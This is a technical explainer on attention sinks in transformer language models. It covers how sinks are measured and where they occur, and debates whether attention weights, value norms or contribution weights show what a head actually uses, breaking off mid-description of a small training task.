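# Attention sinks and the interpretability of transformer language models

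## What an attention sink is and how it is measured

In transformer language models, an attention sink is a token position that receives a disproportionate share of attention from many other positions, usually regardless of which token is there. In most current models it is the first position in the text. Sinks matter to interpretability, the study of what a trained model computes and how, because attention is the only route for information to pass from one position in a text to another. Anyone with access to the model's weights can also print the attention as a table of numbers. When half the attention in that table goes to a start marker or a full stop, it is unclear how much the table reveals about how the model reached its answer.

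### Tokens, heads and the softmax

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or control symbols. Many models place a "beginning of sequence" marker, the BOS token, before the text. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of these models, gives each token a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) and revises it through a stack of layers. In each layer, a set of attention heads brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward layer then transforms each position's vector separately. The heads and the feed-forward layer add their outputs to the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. In the pseudo-code for GPT-2 in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a layer's output is its input plus the heads' contributions and the feed-forward contribution. A head whose output is close to zero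 therefore leaves the stream almost unchanged.

At every position, each head computes three vectors from the residual stream by multiplying it with three trained matrices. These are the query, the key and the value. The head compares the query $q_i$ at position $i$ with the key $k_j$ at position $j$ and obtains a score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the two vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, and the head's output $o_i$ is the average of the values $v_j$ under those weights:

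$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The model multiplies this output by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. Queries and keys determine how much weight each position gets, and values determine what the head copies from it.

The sums stop at position $i$ because of causal masking. A model trained to predict the next token must not have access to that token when predicting it, so each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, and every later token can attend to the first.

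Softmax exponentiates the attention scores, so every visible token gets a positive weight, and it normalizes the weights at each position to sum to 1. A head must therefore distribute its full unit of attention even when no visible token is relevant.

Under these rules, a sink gets most of a head's attention by default, but a strong match can override it. For example, if a head can attend to five tokens, a sink with score 6 and four ordinary tokens with score 0, then $e^6 \approx 403.4$ and $e^0 = 1$, so the sink gets $403.4/407.4 \approx 0.990$ of the weight and each ordinary token gets about 0.002. If another query matches one ordinary token strongly and raises its score to 10, then $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$, so that token gets about 0.982 of the weight and the sink gets about 0.018, even though the sink's score is still 6.

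If the sink were deleted in the first case, where there is no strong match, the four ordinary tokens would each get an attention weight of 0.25, about a hundred times what they had before. The head would mix four irrelevant values into the residual stream at full strength. A similar effect led to the discovery of sinks.

### How StreamingLLM found the sink

In the summer of 2023 Guangxuan Xiao, an intern at Meta, was trying to make language models handle conversations longer than the texts they had trained on. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with the conversation. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) showed that keeping only the most recent tokens, an obvious way to limit the cache's size, fails as soon as the first tokens are dropped.

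Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when its cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four and the latest 1,020. StreamingLLM, which caches the first four tokens along with the latest ones, kept perplexity stable over texts of 4 million tokens, but the models still had no access to tokens that had left the cache.

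A comparison in the conference version by Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2024) suggests that the problem was not the missing content of the book's opening. A much slower procedure, which rebuilds the whole cache from recent tokens at every step, reached 5.43. It has no access to the opening either, but it treats each window as a fresh text with its own first token.

The attention maps of Llama-2-7B pointed to the cause. Heads above the two lowest layers put heavy weight on the first token, which often drew more than half of all attention at the 4,096th position of a long text. Evicting that token removes most of the softmax denominator and inflates every remaining weight, as in the example above. Xiao recalls in MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* (August 2025) that the term "attention sink" comes from graph theory, where a sink is a node that receives flow and passes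 none on.

To test whether the meaning of the first four tokens mattered, Xiao and colleagues replaced them with newline characters. Perplexity was 5.60, close to the 5.40 with the original tokens, and they concluded that position mattered more than meaning. The test is slightly weaker than it looks because newlines themselves often become sinks in Llama 2. Later experiments with random tokens provided stronger evidence.

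Only one of the four models in that comparison, Llama-2-7B, needed several sinks, although the paper presents this need as typical. Llama-2-7B's perplexity fell from 3,360 with no initial tokens to 11.88 with one, 10.51 with two and 9.59 with four. Falcon-7B, MPT-7B and Pythia-12B recovered fully with a single token. Xiao and colleagues suspected that the need for several sinks arose because training texts had no consistent first token. Llama 2's developers added the start marker before cutting the data into chunks, so a more or less random token usually came first.

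Researchers had described this pattern before it was called an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work from 2019. Vig and Belinkov called it "null attention", and Clark and colleagues described a "no-op" in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. All three names include a guess about what the head does. "Null" and "no-op" imply that it does nothing, and a sink in graph theory is a node with no outgoing edges.

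### Measuring a sink

The most widely used measure is the sink rate of Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For each head $h$ in layer $l$ they average the attention that position $k$ receives from every position able to see it. They then count the share of heads in which that average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{ik}^{l,h}, \qquad \text{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\alpha_k^{l,h} > \epsilon\right]$$

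Here $T$ is the length of the text, $L$ the number of layers and $H$ the number of heads in each. The usual setting is $k = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$. For comparison, perfectly even attention over 64 tokens would give the first token an average of about 0.07. With this measure Gu and colleagues obtained the following rates, in per cent of heads:

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
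|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.00 | 70.29 | 62.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49 | 75.21 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.47 | 90.13 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.02 | 91.23 | 0.00 |

The column for random tokens shows that sinks do not depend on meaningful text. The last column contains zeros because attention spreads across the repeated tokens. Gu and colleagues proved that when every token is the same, a model without position-specific input vectors computes the same internal state at every position, so the first token is no better a sink than the others. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to its input, so its first token still stands out.

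A sink rate means little without its threshold. Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose one. They chose 0.3 because it was fairly strict and the resulting rate varied little with text length; at higher thresholds, the rate falls more steeply as texts get longer. Barbero and colleagues applied the same formula with a threshold of 0.8 and found a rate of 45.97% for Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model that scores 99.02% in the table. The two rates are not directly comparable, though the threshold may not account for the whole gap because the prompts and model versions also differ. The often-quoted figure of about 80% for Llama 3.1 405B also uses the 0.8 threshold.

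In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) call a position $s$ an ε-sink for a set of queries if every query in the set gives it a weight of at least $1 - \epsilon$. A smaller ε makes this definition stricter, whereas in the sink rate a larger ε is stricter.

The worked example shows how the two definitions differ. Suppose half of a head's queries find no match and give the sink a weight of 0.990, while the other half find a strong match and give it 0.018. The average is 0.504, so the head counts towards the sink rate at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.8. For the unmatched queries alone, the position is an ε-sink with ε = 0.01. For all queries together, it is one only if ε is at least 0.982, which requires a weight of only 0.018. Unlike the average, the ε-definition can distinguish a head that switches between two states from one that always gives the sink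 half its weight, if the researcher states which queries are in the set. Fesser and colleagues also report a continuous strength, the mean weight over the chosen queries, which needs no cut-off.

Other measures compare a token with the average token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives more than τ times the mean total attention, with 1,000 as an example of τ. The weights that each position assigns sum to 1, so the mean total received is exactly 1, and no token can receive more than the number of tokens in the text. With τ = 1,000, a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer therefore cannot contain a sink.

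Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*, use a much lower threshold of five times the average attention score, or $5/N$ for a text of $N$ tokens. Causal masking alone can push the first token above this threshold. If every position spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier positions, the first token would average $(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/N)/N$, which exceeds $5/N$ once a text has 83 tokens. Yu and colleagues chose the factor after plotting the scores and seeing a clear gap between the high-attention tokens and the rest, so their sinks are probably real. It would not be safe to use the same factor on another model without repeating that check.

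Some papers don't use a threshold. *Surgery* (2026) defines the sink token as whichever token receives the most attention, at any position, so every text has one, leaving its strength in each head to be measured. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that in GPT2-Medium the first token is the most attended in 76% of query-head pairs and receives 52% of all attention. The 52% figure is perhaps the easiest to interpret because it is a share of the total, but it doesn't show whether that share comes from a few heads or from nearly all of them.

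### Definitions that presuppose a function

The measures described so far use only attention weights, but many verbal definitions add a condition on the token's content. Su and colleagues hold that the essential property of a sink is a mismatch between the high attention a token draws and its limited contribution. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise refers to "semantically uninformative tokens".

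"Uninformative" can describe either a token's text or the vector the model builds at its position. The text of a BOS marker or a full stop means almost nothing to a reader, but its vector several layers up may still be useful to the model. A full stop in the middle of a text can attend to everything before it, so its vector could hold a summary of the sentence. The first token cannot attend to later text, but its value vector could still add the same component to every position that attends to it. Experiments are needed to determine whether either happens in a given head.

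A definition of an attention sink is more useful if it doesn't require the sink's contribution to be negligible. With that requirement, the claim that sinks carry no information would be true by definition, because a heavily attended position that did carry information would not count as a sink. Fesser and colleagues define a sink without assuming any mechanism, so they can ask what each one does. In the vision models they studied, the same attention pattern came from two different mechanisms. Under this neutral definition, it is still true as an observation that sinks mostly fall on tokens with little content.

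### Where sinks occur

Attention sinks form at the first position far more often than anywhere else, with or without a BOS token. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026) finds the sink there in both Llama-3.2-1B, whose input begins with a true BOS token, and Qwen2.5, whose input begins by default with an ordinary word or a chat-formatting symbol. Small models have sinks too. Gu and colleagues found them even in Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. Newer designs have not removed the pattern. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that many heads still put noticeable weight on the first token, and that some continued to do so after the developers added a learned sink bias, a trained number in the softmax denominator meant to absorb that weight.

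Training determines whether the sink depends on the position or the particular token. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with and without a BOS token. In models trained without one, the sink formed on whatever token came first, in about 65% of heads. When BOS had always come first in training, the rate was 90.84% with BOS present and 0.05% without it, and removing BOS raised the model's prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The newline result of Xiao and colleagues is consistent with these findings, because Llama 2 had mostly seen arbitrary tokens in the first position during training. Training can also move the sink. When Gu and colleagues fixed one token in the second or third position of every training sequence, the sink formed there.

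Sinks also appear later in a text. Yu and colleagues ran Llama2-7B-chat on 1,800 samples from 18 datasets and recorded every token that passed their threshold. The BOS token accounted for 48.2% of the cases, full stops for 28.5%, newlines for 18.9% and colons for 1.9%. These percentages are based on counts of occurrences, so common tokens rank high partly because they are common. They don't measure how much attention each token drew.

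Wong and colleagues found a less regular kind of sink in long mathematical reasoning texts. In DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of one text looked ordinary up to layer 22 and then became sinks. Across their experiments, these secondary sinks lasted between 2 and 22 layers and drew less attention than the first token. They appeared in the Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families and in QwQ, but not in Llama 3.1 or Phi-4. Wong and colleagues detected them by looking for tokens whose residual-stream vector points in nearly the same direction as the BOS token's, rather than by using attention weights. A sink rate computed only for the first position would not include any of these sinks.

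The pattern also varies with depth, and in most models the lowest layers show little of it. Yu and colleagues saw sinks mainly in the intermediate layers of Llama2-7B-chat, while its final layer attended mostly to nearby tokens.

Language models of other designs have sinks in other places. In BERT, the sink is the separator symbol that marks the end of a passage. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) finds that sinks in the translation model NLLB-200 depend on a token's type rather than its position, and are chiefly language tags and punctuation. Diffusion language models refine a whole text over repeated passes, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that their sinks move from pass to pass, often landing on blanks or on placeholders for words still to come. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the first position in an image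 generator was the most attended one less than 0.1% of the time.

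## Attention weight and information moved

An attention head can put 90% of its attention weight on the first token and copy almost no information from it. Whether this makes a model harder to interpret depends on what "interpretable" means. Researchers use the word for at least three properties, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Map-level interpretability means the attention weights alone show what a head used. Researchers establish this by comparing the weights with an independent measure of what each position contributed. Mechanism-level interpretability means someone can describe the computation and confirm the description by intervening in the model. For example, if a head supposedly ignores the value at some position, replacing that value with zeros should make almost no difference. A complete description must also explain why the head's queries match that position's key. Behaviour-level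 interpretability means the description predicts the model's answers, ideally on inputs unlike those that led to it.

An attention map can be misleading about a sink even when the sink's mechanism can be explained. Fesser and colleagues intervened on sinks in vision transformers, including a group whose values were close to zero. Setting those values to zero hardly changed the model's final representation of the image. Giving the sink an ordinary token's value, or blocking attention to it, was much more disruptive. Someone looking at the attention map would wrongly conclude that these heads drew heavily on one position. The interventions support a simple account in which the heads attend to the sink when they have nothing to add to the representation.

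An attention pattern can also help predict a behaviour without causing it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) used models' attention patterns on familiar inputs to predict how they would treat unfamiliar ones. It compared populations of models trained on two tasks, one with strings of brackets and one with English questions. Certain patterns predicted that a model would follow a hierarchical rule, even though causal tests suggested that those patterns worked against it. Predictions of this kind are still hard to make, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures to generalize as a significant challenge for current methods.

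### From attention to explanation

The best-known dispute about attention maps began in 2019, before anyone used the term "attention sink", and mostly concerned the map level. Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative and its attention falls mainly on the word "waste". To conclude that "waste" was responsible for the verdict, a reader needs three premises:

1. The more weight a position gets, the more its vector contributes to the output of the attention layer.
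2. The vector at a position represents the word at that position.
3. The prediction depends on where the attention went, so different weights would have led to a different prediction.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested two consequences of this reasoning. If attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Most of the experiments used BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then averages those vectors. The ten datasets covered text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

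For the first test, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention and compared that ranking with two others. One was based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in a word's input, and the other on how much the prediction changed when the word was deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. On IMDB film reviews, attention agreed with gradients at 0.37 and with deletion at about 0.30. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, agreement was about 0.1. The gradient and deletion rankings generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

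The agreement improved when Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, rising to about 0.65 on IMDB. They suspected that the BiLSTM had caused the lower agreement, because the vector it produces at one word can include information from every other word. The second premise then fails, because an attention layer that uses the vector at "waste" may also be using information from other words.

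In the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and changed the weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and often found little change in the prediction, even when the original attention had concentrated on a few words. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals without changing the output by more than 0.01 in the classification tasks. In many texts, the weights they found differed from the originals by almost as much as the measure allowed. In one negative review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and got the same output. The clearest exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records. When a record indicated diabetes, the evidence was in a few words, and shifting attention away from them changed the prediction.

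Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the second test. Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand for each text, although the part of the network that computes them is trained together with the rest. They had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and a classifier with two possible answers reduces all their weights to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention could still provide an explanation, even if it was not the only one.

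They proposed four tests of their own. The simplest was to train models whose attention was always uniform. On a news dataset, such a model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1) of 0.960, against 0.964 with ordinary attention. Since this task doesn't need attention, we can learn little about attention by shuffling the weights on it. On the diabetes task, uniform attention lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies between training runs. It varied a great deal for records of patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's extreme alternatives less striking there.

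In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from a trained BiLSTM and imposed them on a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On IMDB, this network scored 0.863 with uniform weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the BiLSTM's. The BiLSTM's weights also gave the highest scores on the other three datasets. They evidently contained information about which words mattered, and a different model could use it.

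Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to match the original predictions while distributing attention differently. This worked, although the attention differed less than in the hand-set examples. One IMDB model scored 0.906, about the same as the original, with an average difference in attention of 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.693. When they imposed weights from a more extreme model of this kind on the simple network, its IMDB score fell to 0.700, below the score for uniform weights. On a task about types of anaemia, however, weights from such a model did as well as the original weights.

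The two papers are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Learned attention weights are not arbitrary, but a model can reach the same predictions with different ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. They concede that the alternative weights they trained should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in attention. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) asks why researchers who want to rank input words by their importance to a prediction would use attention when they already have methods designed for it, including gradients.

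### The premise that sinks undermine

Sinks mainly cast doubt on the first premise, that attention weight measures contribution. In Jain and Wallace's BiLSTMs, the attention layer computed scores from the word vectors and then averaged those same vectors. A transformer head, however, uses separate trained matrices for keys and values. A token can therefore have a key that matches almost every query and a value close to zero, so a large weight on that token moves very little information.

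Some sinks also undermine the second premise. If a full stop has a large value vector that summarizes the preceding sentence, a head that attends to it receives information about that sentence rather than about the full stop.

Sinks can satisfy the third premise for the wrong reason. When Xiao and colleagues dropped the first tokens from Llama-2-13B's cache, the model's predictions collapsed, so they clearly depended on where the attention went. But dropping those tokens also inflates the weights on the remaining ones, which can cause the collapse even if the sink contributed nothing. A large change after altering the weights therefore doesn't show that the heavily weighted token supplied the information behind the prediction.

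### Measuring the vector as well as the weight

The obvious correction is to include the vector that the weight multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote a head's contribution to the residual stream at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the head's input at position $j$, $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value, and $W^O$ is the matrix the model applies before adding the result to the stream. Matrix multiplication is linear, so applying $W^O$ to each value before averaging gives the same result as applying it to the average. The size of position $j$'s contribution is then $\|A_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, the norm, or length, of the weighted vector.

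Suppose a head gives a sink a weight of 0.9 and an ordinary token a weight of 0.1. If the sink's transformed value has norm 0.1, the sink contributes a vector of norm $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. If the ordinary token's transformed value has norm 5, that token contributes a vector of norm $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. The ordinary token's contribution is more than five times as large, with one ninth of the weight.

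Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. The transformed vectors varied enough in length to matter, and in the head with the most variation, the longest was about 13 times as long as the shortest. BERT's separator symbol, its opening symbol, commas and full stops all had large attention weights, as earlier work had found, but their contributions were generally small.

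In BERT, attention weight and vector length tended to offset each other for special tokens and punctuation. Their rank correlation was −0.69 for the separator, −0.34 for the opening symbol and −0.25 for commas and full stops, but only −0.06 for all other tokens. The separator's vector was usually shorter when the separator received more attention, which supports the idea that attending to it is a no-op.

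The same method showed that common words had shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT gave common words less influence through their values rather than their attention weights.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested norms against human annotations. They trained a German-to-English translation model, used its attention to match each English word with a German one, and compared the matches with the annotations. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using norms. Part of the improvement came from the end-of-sentence marker, which had large weights but short vectors. The choice of which English word to match the attention with had a larger effect. Using weights, the best error rate was 47.7% with the word the model was about to produce and 29.8% with the word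 it had just received.

### What norms leave out

A norm measures a vector's length but not its direction. In the worked example, the sink contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the ordinary token one of length 0.5. The head's output has length 0.59 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.41 if they point in opposite directions, although their norms are the same in both cases. In an extreme case, two contributions of length 0.5 cancel completely and the head outputs zero, but both tokens would still be rated as important in a norm-based analysis.

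Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, addressed this by measuring how far each weighted vector points along the final output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle y_i,\, A_{ij} f(x_j)\rangle}{\|y_i\|^2} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\|f(x_j)\|}{\|y_i\|}\,\cos\big(y_i, f(x_j)\big)$$

These numbers sum to 1 and can be negative. When the two vectors in the example point in opposite directions, the ordinary token contributes 1.22 and the sink −0.22. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also allow $y_i$ to be the combined output of all heads in a layer, so that a head with a tiny output contributes little.

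Using that version on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that attention weight explained 45% of the variation in contribution among ordinary tokens but only 8% for the first token, so the attention map is a much poorer guide to contribution at a sink. For ordinary tokens, multiplying the weight by the vector's relative length raised the share explained to 58%, and multiplying it instead by the vector's alignment with the output raised it to 83%. Direction therefore mattered more than length, which is all that norms measure.

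On average, the first token received 0.708 of the attention in this model and supplied 0.142 of the contribution. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the figures were 0.632 and 0.243. The exact figures for the first model are somewhat uncertain because the paper reports the same ones for a model with 3 billion parameters. Positive and negative contributions can also cancel out when averaged.

Removing a small contribution can still worsen a model's predictions. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value pointed slightly away from those of other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2, while the others had a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. When they shrank the first token's value towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, perplexity rose steadily. Zeroing a sink's value had little effect in the vision experiments, but Fesser and colleagues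 had selected sinks whose values were already close to zero, whereas the Llama intervention changed the first token's value across 29 layers.

The interpretation of their deletion tests depends on what "important" means. The researchers ranked tokens by different measures, set the values of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero and recorded the damage to the model's predictions. Contribution weights gave better rankings than attention or norms, but the main test exempted sinks from deletion. Without that exemption, deleting the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse at once. The researchers concluded that attention had wrongly ranked sinks as critical. Yet in this kind of test, greater damage from deleting the top tokens normally counts as evidence for a ranking. The collapse counts against attention only if "important" refers to a token's meaning, and supports it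 if "important" refers to what the model needs in order to work.

None of these measures shows what happens after a vector enters the residual stream. Later layers may cancel a long vector or make no use of it, and a short one may determine which of two almost equally likely answers the model gives. Researchers therefore often combine norms with ablation. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) measures a head's activity by the average length of its output vectors, an approach based on that of Kobayashi and colleagues. It then sets the head's output to zero to test the head's causal effect. It measures the length before the model applies $W^O$, which can stretch or shrink a vector, so the lengths are not strictly comparable between heads.

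### Sinks in a translation model

Many analyses still use raw attention weights, and *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* shows how much a sink can affect them. The study examined the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. It measured cross-attention, through which the part of the model that writes the translation attends to the source sentence. Researchers often use these weights to infer which source word corresponds to which translated word. For 1,000 English sentences translated into four African languages, the attention was distributed as follows, in per cent:

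| Translation into | Content tokens | Special symbols, mainly the end-of-sentence marker | Punctuation | Language tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 16.5 | 78.1 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Kikuyu | 9.4 | 86.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Somali | 13.3 | 82.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Luo | 9.2 | 85.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The paper's introduction attributes the sinks to language tags and punctuation, but its own measurements point overwhelmingly to the end-of-sentence marker. In a smaller test with German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, content tokens received 17–20% of the attention. The paper also argues that a token's type, not its position, makes it a sink, but these data can't separate the two because the end-of-sentence marker always comes last.

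A sink of this size distorts almost any statistic computed from raw weights. Suppose two heads each give 0.9 of their attention to the same marker and the remaining 0.1 to a content word, a different one for each head. Their weights have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although the heads share no content word. Averages over many sentences are distorted too, because the marker appears in every sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads looked sharply focused mainly because of the sink. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that their average attention entropy, which is higher when attention is more evenly spread, was 1.21 with the first token included and 2.61 without it.

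The NLLB-200 study corrected for attention to non-content tokens by setting their weights to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. Its main measure, which it calls "similarity", then rose from 36.7% to 70.7% when the model received the correct translation up to each word, and from 28.7% to 53.8% when the model continued from its own output. The study concludes that raw weights understate the similarity of content by almost half.

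However, the measure is the cosine between a sentence's average attention and a perfectly even distribution, and removing a dominant token raises that cosine almost automatically. If one of 22 tokens has a weight of 0.83 and the others share the rest equally, the cosine is 0.26, and after filtering it is exactly 1. The increase confirms that the sink was large, but it isn't evidence that the filtered weights match words correctly. Comparing them with human word alignments, as Kobayashi and colleagues did, would have tested that.

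In the study's other main result, filtering widened the gap between the two modes from 8.0 to 16.9 percentage points. But as a share of the higher score, the gap grew only from 22% to 24%, so most of the widening came from the change of scale. The paper also describes attention as more diffuse when the model continues from its own output, but a lower score on this measure means more concentrated attention.

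Its comparisons between languages are also difficult to assess because the filtered entropies it reports, 6.50 to 6.89 bits, are too high to describe attention within single sentences. The source sentences averaged 22.4 tokens, and attention over 22 tokens can't have an entropy above about 4.5 bits.

Filtering may also discard useful information. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) found in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* that translation models attend to uninformative source tokens to control how much a prediction relies on the source sentence versus the words already translated. On this account, heavy attention to the end-of-sentence marker is a good indication that the model is relying on its own earlier output, even though it is a poor guide to word alignment.

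Rescaling removes that indication. Suppose that at one step the marker has a weight of 0.95 and two content words have 0.04 and 0.01. At another step, the marker has 0.05 and the same words have 0.76 and 0.19. After filtering, the content words have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 at both steps. Multiplying the original weights by the lengths of the transformed values would preserve the difference. If those lengths are the same at both steps, each content word contributes 19 times as much at the second step as at the first. The NLLB-200 study did not measure value vectors, so it can't show how little the marker contributed or how much the model was drawing on the source sentence at each step.

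## Sinks as a way for a head to do nothing

According to the no-op account, an attention sink whose value is close to zero is useful because it lets a head do almost nothing. Su and colleagues describe a version of this account as a widely discussed explanation of sinks.

A head can't attend to nothing, because softmax makes its attention weights sum to one. At many positions the head has nothing useful to add, because the relation it detects is absent from the text, and attending to ordinary tokens there would add an average of irrelevant values to the residual stream. If one position is always visible and has a value close to zero, the head can put nearly all its weight there and leave the residual stream almost unchanged. Training should therefore favour heads that use such a position.

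Suppose the sink in the earlier five-token example has a value vector of length 0.1 and the four ordinary tokens have value vectors of length 5. When no token matches the query, the sink gets a weight of 0.990 and the head's output is at most 0.15 long. When one ordinary token matches strongly, that token gets a weight of 0.982 and the output is about 4.9 long.

The head's output can be split into the part from the sink $s$ and the part from everything else:

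$$o_i = A_{is}\,v_s + (1 - A_{is})\sum_{j \neq s} \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{is}}\,v_j$$

The sum on the right is what the head would output if the sink did not exist. If $v_s$ is zero, the sink only multiplies that output by $1 - A_{is}$, so a weight of 0.99 on the sink reduces the output to 1% of its size. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) calls this factor an implicit gate.

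A head can do nothing this way only if the sink's value vector $v_s$ is small. Fesser and colleagues prove that a head with all its weight on one position outputs exactly zero only if the value vector there is zero. If the sink's weight is at least $1-\epsilon$, the output's length is at most $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, then the triangle inequality gives $\|v_s\| \le (\delta + \epsilon V_{\max})/(1-\epsilon)$.

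A head could also output nothing without a sink if the values of ordinary tokens cancelled out, but that would be fragile because the values change with the text. When Fesser and colleagues trained a single head on a task that required it to suppress its output under certain conditions, it formed a sink rather than using spread-out cancellation in every run they tested.

The account assumes that heads often have nothing to add and that their sinks let them add almost nothing. Both assumptions still need evidence from trained models.

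### The separator in BERT

The idea of a no-op came from research on BERT. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined all 144 heads of BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, the two separator symbols in each passage received more than half of the attention, compared with the roughly 1/64 they would get if attention were spread evenly.

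Clark and colleagues concluded that the separator was unlikely to be collecting a summary of the passage for other heads to use. If it were, attention from the separator should spread widely over the passage, but more than 90% of it went to the two separators.

Clark and colleagues found better evidence in heads with a recognizable function. In one head in layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs. The word with the most attention was the correct verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for a rule that always picks the word two places to the left. Words that aren't nouns, which are rarely direct objects, mostly attended to the separator in this head. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply.

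To test this, they measured how sensitive BERT's training loss was to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 upwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, the loss was hardly sensitive to the separator's weight. The reason this supports a no-op is visible in the formula for the gradient, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}} = \left\langle \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i},\, v_j \right\rangle$$

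A gradient near zero means that the value $v_j$ is short or points in a direction that makes little difference to the loss. Kobayashi and colleagues later found that the separator's vector tends to be shorter when the separator gets more attention, which suggests that length is at least part of the reason for the small gradient.

The gradient measures the effect of changing one attention weight while the others stay fixed, which softmax does not allow. In a working head, any weight taken from the separator goes to other tokens, whose values may be large. The test therefore shows that BERT gets little from the separator's value, but not that BERT would work equally well if its heads attended to something else.

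### Heads that switch on and off

If a sink is a default, a head should stop attending to it when there is something useful to copy. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, designed a small task, called Bigram-Backcopy, in which they knew exactly when that would be. They generated each training sequence as follows:

1. The sequence begins with a BOS token, followed by characters from a set of 64.
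2. After most characters, the next one is drawn at random with probabilities that depend only on the current character. Guo and colleagues estimated these probabilities from Shakespeare's plays.
3. Three common characters, "t", "e" and the space, are triggers. After a trigger, the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger, so "mt" is followed by "m".

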